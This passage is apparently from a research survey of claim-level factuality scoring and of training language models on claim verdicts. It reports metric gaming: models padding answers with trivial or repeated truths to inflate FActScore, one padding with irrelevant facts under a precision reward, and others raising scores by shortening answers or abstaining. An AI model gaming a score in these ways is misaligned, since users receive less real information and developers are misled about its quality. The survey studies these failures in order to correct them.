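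A program can estimate the score accurately and still give poor feedback on individual claims. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims are true, and that the program rejects 80 true claims and approves 80 false ones. Its estimate of 80% is correct, but 80 of its 200 rejections are wrong. Min and colleagues similarly found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but tended to overestimate precision because most of its errors were false approvals. The smaller model's false approvals and false rejections roughly cancelled out.

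### Context, opinions and evidence

Later systems handle the middle steps more carefully. *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs a language model to return nothing for a sentence without a verifiable statement, and to keep only the factual part of a mixed one. "Marie Curie was a brilliant physicist" would become "Marie Curie was a physicist". The model also uses the question and the rest of the answer to replace pronouns and vague references, and otherwise changes as little as possible.

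Language models now seem to extract claims accurately, but they sometimes leave out necessary context. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, but 13 others (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. At that rate, a biography with 35 claims would contain about one that a judge could not interpret. To preserve context, He, Yen and colleagues prefer claims that describe a complete event or state, even if they contain more than one detail, in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025).

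It is harder to tell how well programs recognise opinions. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) sorts extracted claims into factual claims, opinions, non-claims and others, but 661 of its 678 claims fall into one class. A program that put every claim in that class would be 97.5% accurate without recognising any opinions.

The verdict also needs more than two options, because a claim without support may be true but obscure. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it cannot verify. A developer training on the verdicts might reasonably treat the two differently. Their evaluator draws on a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, and it writes an explanation with each verdict. On ten sets of claims with human labels, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.7%, compared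 with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. At that level, even a perfect list of claims would have produced many wrong verdicts, though newer models probably do better.

Some systems filter claims without reaching a verdict on each one. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a claim c the score

R(c) = max_d [sim(x, d) · sim(c, d)]₊

where x is the question, d is a retrieved document, sim measures similarity of meaning, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. If a page about Curie's prizes has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, the claim scores 0.72. The system drops claims below a threshold, which its developers set using claims that a language model has already labelled. The weakness is that similarity is not support. Changing "Chemistry" to "Physics" alters one word of the claim about 1911, so the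 false version could score almost as high as the true one.

### The same text with different scores

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the splitting method affects FActScore. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models, split each biography in several ways and calculated the score for each method.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims faithful to the original sentence | FActScore |
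|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier project | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with finer examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Prompt plus a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| PredPatt, a parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The method used to split text into claims can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with FActScore's prompt (55.9% to 52.2%) but lower with PredPatt (35.6% to 36.8%).

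PredPatt finds each predicate in a sentence, such as a verb, along with the words that belong to it, and a language model then turns the pieces into sentences. This produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees, and "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Wikipedia is unlikely to support such claims, so the splitter's errors lowered the biography's score.

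Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with its original sentence and removing any that the sentence does not support. Removing these claims raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0% with FActScore's prompt and from 24.1% to 27.6% with PredPatt. The gap between the methods hardly changed, so unfaithful claims explain only a small part of it. FActScore's prompt also tends to produce overlapping claims, such as "Curie won a prize", "Curie won the 1911 prize" and "Curie won the 1911 prize in Physics", so the average counts some facts several times.

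Splitting a claim into parts does not always improve the verdicts. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialised checkers and cost two to four times as much. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims about numbers, splitting did help, especially when a claim was partly right. Separate questions about each part led the system to better evidence.

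*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Splitting improved accuracy only when each part came with its own matching evidence. When the checker received the same evidence for every part, splitting did not help and sometimes did harm.

The best size for a claim also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on single-fact claims, and trained a small model to choose how finely to split. Hu and colleagues' *Decomposition Dilemmas* also warns against splitting too finely. *CREDENCE* (2026) shows that asking a language model to repair a bad split can make the split worse, whereas repairing it with fixed rules never increases the number of compound claims if the underlying parser makes no mistakes.

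### Padding with trivial truths

A model can exploit the score by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models to do this. One version of each model stated obvious facts, such as that a footballer plays football, and another repeated easy facts in different words.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
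| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, released in 2019, has far less factual knowledge than Mistral 7B, yet it scored much higher with obvious facts than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Padding could also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

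Core, their remedy, selects which claims to count. It never counts two claims if one implies the other, and it gives each claim the weight

w(c) = min_h [−log P(c | h)]

where h runs over a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". If "Curie is famous" has a probability of 0.95 given such a statement, its weight is 0.05. If "Curie was born in Warsaw" has a probability of 0.01, its weight is 4.6. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight, so specific claims replace obvious ones.

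After Core filtered the claims, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals. But Core also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and it is unclear which score is more accurate because those answers have no human labels. The filter matters most when developers train a model on the score, since training would otherwise reward padding.

### True claims that add up to a falsehood

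Splitting a false statement can produce claims that are all true. "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" is false because her 1911 prize was in Chemistry. A splitter that separates the year from the field produces "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics". Both are true, since she also shared the Physics prize in 1903. An answer containing the original error could therefore score 100%.

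Splitting a text into separate claims can also lose the order and cause of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts Amy's outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although each event did happen.

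To test whether checkers detect events in the wrong order, the researchers took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. A checker then scored the correct and altered summaries against the full story. The researchers used a measure on which 50% means the checker cannot tell the two apart and 100% means it always scores the correct one higher.

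FActScore reached 50.5%, no better than guessing. The same language model reached 64.2% when it evaluated each summary as a whole, so splitting the summaries into claims had removed information needed to evaluate them. Zheng and colleagues' own method also checks the order of events, in effect treating "the violence came before the outing" as another claim, and it beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

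A list of an answer's claims also cannot show what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Given a list of the claims an answer should contain, a program can measure recall, the share of those claims that appear. He, Yen and colleagues measured recall by giving models the exact list to write from. Even the best models they tested, from 2025 or earlier, added or omitted something in more than 70% of their answers.

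### Sentences, triples, graphs and formulas

One way to keep the connections between facts is to give each claim more structure.

| Structure | The false claim about 1911 | How a checker judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" | A person or language model compares it with a text |
| Triple of subject, relation and object | (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | A program looks for the same triple in a database |
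| Meaning graph | One award, with links to Curie, Physics and 1911 | A program looks for an award with the same links |
| Logical formula | ∃e [winner(e, Curie) ∧ field(e, Physics) ∧ year(e, 1911)] | A solver tests whether it follows from known facts and rules |

A program can look up a triple without interpreting a sentence. But this triple has no place for the year, so it would match Curie's 1903 prize and the program would approve a false claim. The graph and the formula avoid this error because they require a single award e to have all three properties.

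Triples and graphs have long been used to check text. Wanner and colleagues cite a 2019 project that extracted relations from a summary and compared them with relations from a reference, and a 2020 project that judged each link in a sentence's grammatical parse. Their own results suggest that extra structure doesn't guarantee quality. PredPatt produced the least faithful claims of all the methods, and a language model given a grammatical parse produced fewer and less faithful claims than one given only the sentence, though both the parser and the language model are now old.

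Formulas let a solver draw conclusions from several facts at once, but only if someone has written down the background knowledge. A record that Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1911 does not by itself contradict a claim that she also won the Physics prize that year. To reject that claim, the solver also needs a rule, for example that the list of Physics winners is complete.

Logical checks can also leave the facts untested. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) tests whether the diagnosis in an AI-written radiology report follows from the findings in the same report. This check improved precision and missed only slightly more correct diagnoses. But if the model misread the scan, a wrong diagnosis may follow from the wrong findings and pass the check. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's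 reasoning into logic and identifies the premises that step relies on, so a reviewer can at least see what else to check.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Company policies suit this approach because they already consist of rules. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against such a policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first posted in November 2025, describe how it works. Language models translate the policy into variables and rules, M. They translate each answer into premises P, such as "the visitor is a senior", and a conclusion C, such as "the visitor cannot enter". A solver then gives one of four main verdicts:

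- Valid: C is true in every case that fits M and P.
- Invalid: C is false in every such case.
- Satisfiable: C is true in some cases and false in others.
- Impossible: P contradicts M.

In the researchers' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that they can't afford it. The low-season fee is $37.50, so with the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75 in cash. But visitors can buy credits worth a dollar for 60 cents each. Using them limits the discount to 25%, which brings the total before tax to $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits bought for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, which comes to about $35.34 with tax. The solver found this possibility and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

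The arithmetic is reliable only if the translation is, so three language models translate every answer, and the solver compares the translations by meaning instead of wording. The confidence in a claim is the share of translations that imply it without contradicting its premises. If two translations imply that the visitor cannot enter and one implies the opposite, the first claim has a confidence of 2/3. By default, the service reports an ambiguous translation unless all three agree.

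An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers about policy documents, three times each. Their main measure, "soundness", is 100% minus the percentage of all decisions that were wrong approvals.

| Method | Soundness | Approved answers that were wrong | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 98.4% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) | 28.0% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 99.2% | 14 of 205 (6.8%) | 16.9% |
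| Three translations, all must agree | 99.4% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) | 14.9% |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 98.2% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) | 32.4% |

An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The third column is more informative for someone who has just received an approval, and it shows a smaller benefit from using three translations. About one approved answer in 18 was still wrong, and the service withheld approval from 85% of the valid answers. The researchers argue that this is acceptable in regulated industries, where a false approval does more harm than sending a question to an employee. They created most of the wrong answers by mechanically changing conditions in correct ones, so real chatbot errors might give different results.

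Requiring all three models to agree does not help if an ambiguous policy leads them to the same wrong reading, just as requiring raters to agree does not help if they share a misconception.

### How users correct a translation

Users can correct the translated policy before the service relies on it. A program flags contradictory rules and unused variables. Users can read the rules in formal notation or in English sentences built from fixed templates, and they can describe a mistake in ordinary words for a language model to fix. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect. The solver generates more test cases, whose verdicts follow from the translated rules, so if a user disagrees with one, the fault must be in the rules and not in the translation of the question.

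In one case study, reviewers spent several hours correcting a language model's translation of Ryanair's refund policy into rules. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later section allows refunds for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model had translated both as rules without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger who was refused boarding could get a refund, the service returned "impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules.

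After the corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 valid answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. About two thirds of the test questions may have influenced the corrections, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

The verdicts can also help a chatbot revise its answers. In a test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that Amazon's service approved from 9% to 46%. But repeated revision can also produce wrong answers that the checker happens to accept. Another test used 14 questions whose answers were not in the documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's service had approved an answer to one of them, while the other methods had approved answers to between nine and 14.

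### A faulty parse that passes the solver

Grammatical formulas often have the wrong meaning, and a solver will process them as rigorously as correct ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that 96.1% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, were grammatically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. For linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events, more than 90% were grammatical and 44.4% to 86.1% had the right meaning, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

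In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models to repair their formulas using the solver's feedback. They warn that a formula, like a database query, can run successfully and still have the wrong meaning.

A wrong translation can still produce a correct verdict. The park's senior discount applies to visitors over 65. If a model translates this as "65 or over", tests with a 40-year-old or a 70-year-old will give the right result, and only a test with a visitor who is exactly 65 will reveal the mistake. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), other researchers have trained a model to detect translations that are wrong but leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

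### When more structure helps

Extra structure makes feedback more reliable when the error is in how facts are combined, as with Curie's prizes or the park's credits, and when people can check the parse before many answers depend on it. A refund policy meets both conditions, since spending a few hours reviewing the parse can improve thousands of later verdicts.

Biographies of arbitrary subjects are usually poorly suited to semantic parsing. Each answer needs a new parse that nobody reviews, and there may be no complete set of records to compare it with. If the parser misreads a fifth of the claims, even a flawless solver will check the wrong claim a fifth of the time, and a developer who trains on the results may penalize the model for the parser's mistakes. Short sentences that keep dates and names together are usually safer for such text, because a person can compare each one with both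 the original answer and the evidence.

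## Training experiments with claim-level feedback

A verdict on each claim lets a trainer penalise the false parts of an answer and keep the true ones. Most researchers who have trained models on such verdicts report higher factual precision. But a model can also raise its precision by making fewer claims, so users may not get more true information. In many of the experiments, similar programs labelled the training data and scored the trained model.

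### Errors that people marked

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested training on marked problems in answers against training on ordinary comparisons between whole answers, using the same annotators, questions and starting model. They used T5-large, a model that is now obsolete. It answered questions from passages that contained the necessary facts, so annotators could check its answers without outside knowledge. The researchers first trained it to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. For about 2,800 more questions, annotators marked false statements, irrelevant text and missing information in one answer, and separately compared four answers with each other. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of feedback, then used PPO to train copies of the model to score well on them.

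| Training | Sentences without a factual error, according to the reward model |
|---|---|
| Imitating 1,000 human answers | 74.9% |
| Imitating human answers to all the training questions | 75.6% |
| 1,000 human answers, then comparisons | 78.1% |
| 1,000 human answers, then marked passages | 81.6% |

The reward model that produced these percentages was also used for the training in the last row, which gives that method an advantage. Its labels also differed from the annotators' on 22% of sentences. But when annotators checked answers to 200 test questions themselves, they also found the fewest factual errors after training on marked passages. Training on comparisons also greatly reduced errors relative to imitating 1,000 answers. The annotators who compared answers were told to base their choices on every error they could find, which is more than most users do.

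The model became more accurate without leaving more out. Annotators found its answers more complete than those of the model trained on comparisons in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. When the researchers reduced the weight of the reward for relevance, answers became 46% longer and the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 76% to 86%, because the model copied more from the passages. A model that answers without passages can't copy from them, so its longer answers would not necessarily be more accurate.

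### Human corrections and explanations

*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb et al., 2022) presents DeFacto, a dataset for which annotators checked 2,561 news summaries generated by PEGASUS, an older model. They found at least one factual error in 71.1% of the summaries. For each faulty summary, they explained the error, wrote an instruction for fixing it and edited the text.

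The researchers then trained models to edit faulty summaries. They measured the results with DAE, a program that scores how well an article supports a summary, from 0 to 1. The original summaries scored 0.704 and the human edits 0.905. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on the edits reached 0.835. When it also received a human-written instruction for each summary, it reached 0.904, and human judges found 97 of 100 such edits more faithful to the article than the original summaries.

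With human instructions, someone still has to find every error. The researchers therefore trained the model to write its own explanation before editing, which raised its score from 0.835 to 0.867. Training it to write an instruction first lowered the score to 0.804. One of the two smaller models showed a different pattern, so the experiment does not establish that explanations are generally the better training target.

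Some of the improvement came from shortening the summaries. Removing information was one of the two most common repairs, and the articles were about 21 times as long as the human edits, compared with 18 times as long as the original summaries. The experiment trained a separate editor and left the model that wrote the summaries unchanged. When other researchers reused the dataset for *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), they found that the explanations in the feedback had missed numerous errors and that some were vague.

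In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) collected corrected answers to questions that require several facts, such as whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. Annotators corrected each answer and its reasoning, chose from four types of error and described what was wrong. They did this for 1,565 general questions and 796 about sports.

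The researchers trained Llama 2 on all this feedback and compared it with the untrained model, whose prompt included four worked examples. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 74.7% on the sports questions but hardly changed on the general questions (60.4% to 60.8%). In a separate set of runs, leaving out the error descriptions raised the sports score from 75.5% to 79.5%, so the corrections seem to account for most of the gain. The researchers did not train a model on correct answers written without reference to the errors, so the gain may have come simply from practice on sports questions. They also scored only the final answer, not the factual precision of the reasoning.

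Training also made the model more likely to judge answers faulty. Before training, it flagged 9.7% of faulty answers and accepted 92.0% of sound ones. Afterwards, it flagged all the faulty answers but accepted only 29.3% of the sound ones. Its accuracy rose from 21.8% to 89.5% because most of the test answers were faulty, and labeling every answer faulty would have scored 85.7%. If the answers came from a more accurate source, most of those this model flagged would be sound.

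### Preference pairs from automatic claim checks

People take a long time to check claims. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, therefore generated their training data without human labels:

1. A language model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people.
2. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia.
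3. For every two biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer.
4. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

Each set of ten biographies makes 45 pairs, so the method produced up to 13,320 pairs from 296 sets. It used the claim checks only to choose the preferred biography in each pair, so the pairs did not record which claims were false.

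A second version scored claims by the model's own confidence instead of checking them against Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This works for subjects without a reference text, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model always answered that Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was in Physics, that false claim would get a perfect score.

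The researchers tested both versions on biographies of 59 other people and, after separate training, on questions about 50 other medical conditions. For comparison, they also tested Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on ordinary human preferences. The table gives the number of correct and false claims per answer for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Biographies: correct | False | Precision | Medical: correct | False | Precision |
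|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, imitation only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, pairs from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Llama 2, pairs from confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat, then pairs from Wikipedia checks | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1% | 9.4 | 5.3 | 68.2% |

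The model trained on Wikipedia checks had a lower error rate than Llama-2-Chat, by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions. But Meta had trained Llama-2-Chat to handle all kinds of requests, while the other model was trained on writing biographies or answering medical questions. The last row is a fairer test of what the pairs add, because both models had the same training on human preferences. In that comparison, precision rose by 8.3 points on biographies and 4.6 on medical questions, with little change in the number of correct claims.

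Wikipedia checks supplied both the training labels and these scores, so Tian and colleagues also paid people to count the facts and errors in answers from the older Llama 1, giving each person the title of the relevant Wikipedia article. These counts confirmed that precision had improved. It rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies, slightly more than the program had measured, and by 17.6 points on medical questions, where the program had measured a rise of 27.2 points.

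### Facts that the model does not know

A true sentence can be a bad training target if the model barely learned the fact in pretraining. Xie and colleagues cite several experiments in which training a model to state such facts encouraged it to invent others. FLAME, a 2024 method, avoids these targets by training the model on its own answers to factual questions instead of text written by people. DPO then trains the model to favour answers with higher factual precision on those questions and more helpful answers on other prompts.

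FLAME's developers reported 47.9% precision on biographies, with no loss of helpfulness relative to ordinary training. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the models at 70 billion parameters and measured 54.2% precision, but they could not reproduce the helpfulness result. An AI judge comparing general helpfulness preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. FLAME's developers had not released their code or reward models, so the difference may come partly from the substitutes used in the replication.

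Xie and colleagues trained an evaluator called FenCE on public datasets of human judgements about claims, then used it to check a second model's answers. When FenCE marked a claim as false, the second model classified the fact as familiar or unfamiliar. It used FenCE's explanation to correct claims about familiar facts and deleted claims about unfamiliar ones. Finally, the researchers trained this model to imitate the best of its original and revised answers, and used DPO to train it to prefer those answers.

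In biographies of 100 people, Llama-3-8B's correct claims rose from 17.8 to 20.4 per answer after training and its false claims fell from 17.2 to 10.8, increasing precision from 51.0% to 65.4%. The trained model said more about famous people and less about obscure ones, and it declined more often to write about the most obscure. The rule about unfamiliar facts contributed little to average precision, since a version that corrected every false claim reached 64.4%.

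### Reinforcement learning on claim scores

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on new answers it writes during training rather than on a fixed set of pairs, so the checker has to judge answers as the model produces them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a program that extracts verifiable claims and compares them with web search results. They cut its time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, using 32 GPUs dedicated to checking.

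Their reward for an answer with T claims, of which F have support, is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ·[1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0]

The first term is close to precision, but adding 1 to the denominator discourages very short answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, while an answer with nine true claims out of ten scores 0.82. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

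The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering and tested it on six sets of prompts. The table shows the effect of different rewards. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
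| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second reward gives the highest precision, but its answers did worst in GPT-4o's evaluation because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave one fact about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues chose the reward for precision and relevance as their main version.

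They also trained a model with DPO on pairs that differed in precision. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The researchers ignored relevance when choosing the pairs, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than DPO. No humans checked the results, and the final scores came from the original version of VeriScore, so errors that both versions make would go unnoticed.

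### Rewards that distinguish abstentions from errors

The answer to a short question is usually a single claim, so one label per answer is enough. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers and gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on one set of questions and tested on four, with and without documents from a search. The table gives averages over the four test sets.

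| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, before | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, after | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without documents, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without documents, after | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

Llama became both more accurate and more cautious when it was given documents. Qwen, without documents, gave about four fewer right answers and about 49 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That is probably an improvement for medical advice, but someone playing a quiz would prefer to have the guesses.

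A reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions had the opposite effect. When given documents, Llama then answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% wrongly, and it almost never abstained. Raising the reward for an abstention from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers on the set used for training from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also cut right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

### How a gain in precision can be empty

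The same rise in precision can come with more correct information or with less:

| Experiment | Precision | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 1 biographies, pairs from confidence | 56.8% → 78.3% | 13.8 → 10.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, imitation of the most precise answers | 45.0% → 55.9% | 23.5 → 17.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 biographies | 51.0% → 65.4% | 17.8 → 20.4 |
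| Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 |

In the second row, readers lost six correct claims per answer, about a quarter of the total, although precision rose by almost 11 points.

An all-or-nothing reward can raise the share of fully supported answers almost entirely by making answers shorter. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a model a reward of 1 if evidence supported every sentence of its answer and 0 otherwise. With a DeepSeek model of 8 billion parameters, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. If every claim is equally likely to be supported, independently of the others, the original figures imply a chance of about 92% per claim. At that rate, an answer with 8.6 claims would be fully supported about 50% of the time, so shorter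 answers may explain almost all of the gain. The same calculation for the smaller Qwen3-4B predicts a rise from 21% to 32%, but the actual figure was 41%, so that model probably did become more accurate.

Wang and colleagues also scored each answer's coverage against a checklist of points that a good answer to the question should include. The DeepSeek model's coverage score fell from 0.364 to 0.163. When the researchers added coverage and relevance to the reward, coverage rose to 0.461 and 38.2% of answers were fully supported. Rewarding coverage alone produced 34.5 claims per answer, but only 14.9% of answers were fully supported.

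Another remedy is to penalize every claim, true or false. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives the model a reward of 1 for each true claim and subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim. A claim with probability q of being true therefore adds q − ε to the reward on average. Including a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true is above 30% when ε is 0.3, or above 80% when ε is 0.8. Developers can lower ε to get more information from the model, but with less precision.

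Abstention can raise a score in the same way if the score leaves out refusals. Amatya and colleagues examined the released version of KnowRL, which rewards a model for declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Its score on SimpleQA rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the measure excluded the questions it declined, which were most of them. Results from their own FLAME model show why right answers, wrong answers and refusals should all be counted. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FLAME gave 32 right answers and 117 wrong ones, while the original model gave 34 and 154. FLAME's precision was higher (21.5% against 18.1%) even though it gave no more right answers, but a user would still have seen 37 fewer wrong ones.

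Testing a model with the same scorer used to train it can also inflate the result, because the model may have learned what that scorer tends to accept. For instance, the gain from Mask-DPO was much smaller when measured with FActScore than with the program that had labelled its training data. Human checks, like those by Tian and colleagues, are the best safeguard, but few of the later studies include them.

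Finally, a gain may be confined to the kind of text used in training. Biographies are popular because they are easy to check against Wikipedia, and most make similar claims about dates, jobs and places. Tian and colleagues trained a separate model for medical questions, so they did not test whether training on biographies helps with other kinds of text. Training can also make a model worse at other tasks, as when Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%.

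### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues tested five methods under the same conditions in October 2026. Three were FLAME, KnowRL and Chen and colleagues' method. The other two were FactAlign, which applies KTO to whole answers and to single sentences, and FAITH, which tells the model how well it seems to know the subject. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and used VeriScore to check the biographies it wrote.

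| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

None of the methods produced more supported claims than the original model. FAITH had the highest precision only because it had learned from short answers and wrote almost nothing. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 10.1% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

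The experiment does not refute the published results. Amatya and colleagues trained each model once, adjusted only a small set of added parameters and used smaller budgets than the original researchers. When they tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method in its original setting, they ran a tenth of the published training. They did not test TruthRL, FenCE or Tian and colleagues' method. But their results suggest that the gains depend on details of the training, and a developer should not expect them from a small run.

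The scores also depended on how the researchers measured them. About two fifths of the longer answers contained true claims that did not address the prompt, and removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the methods' ranking. Both effects were larger than most differences between the methods.

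### Human and automated labels

Automated labels are much cheaper than human ones. Tian and colleagues cite a cost of about $2,000 for professionals to check 505 biographies, at nine minutes each. At that rate, checking their own 2,960 training biographies would have cost about $12,000 and taken 440 hours. Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning used four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, which would have cost about $63,000 and taken 2,400 hours to check. Training would also have had to pause until the checks were done. Human labels cost less when annotators have the evidence in front of them. Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question, and marking errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers.

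Programs can check many more answers than people can, but they also reject true claims when they find no evidence for them. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims from their experiment. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a trainer penalised every rejected claim, about a third of the penalised claims would be true. People can recognise that a claim is true but irrelevant, or that the evidence is out of date. However, they also miss errors, as the gaps in DeFacto's explanations show.

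These experiments do not show whether human or automated labels produce the more accurate model, because none of them trained the same model on both kinds of labels for the same claims. Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of human feedback. Tian and colleagues compared automated claim checks with human preferences for whole answers, so their result could be due to either the source of the labels or their level of detail.

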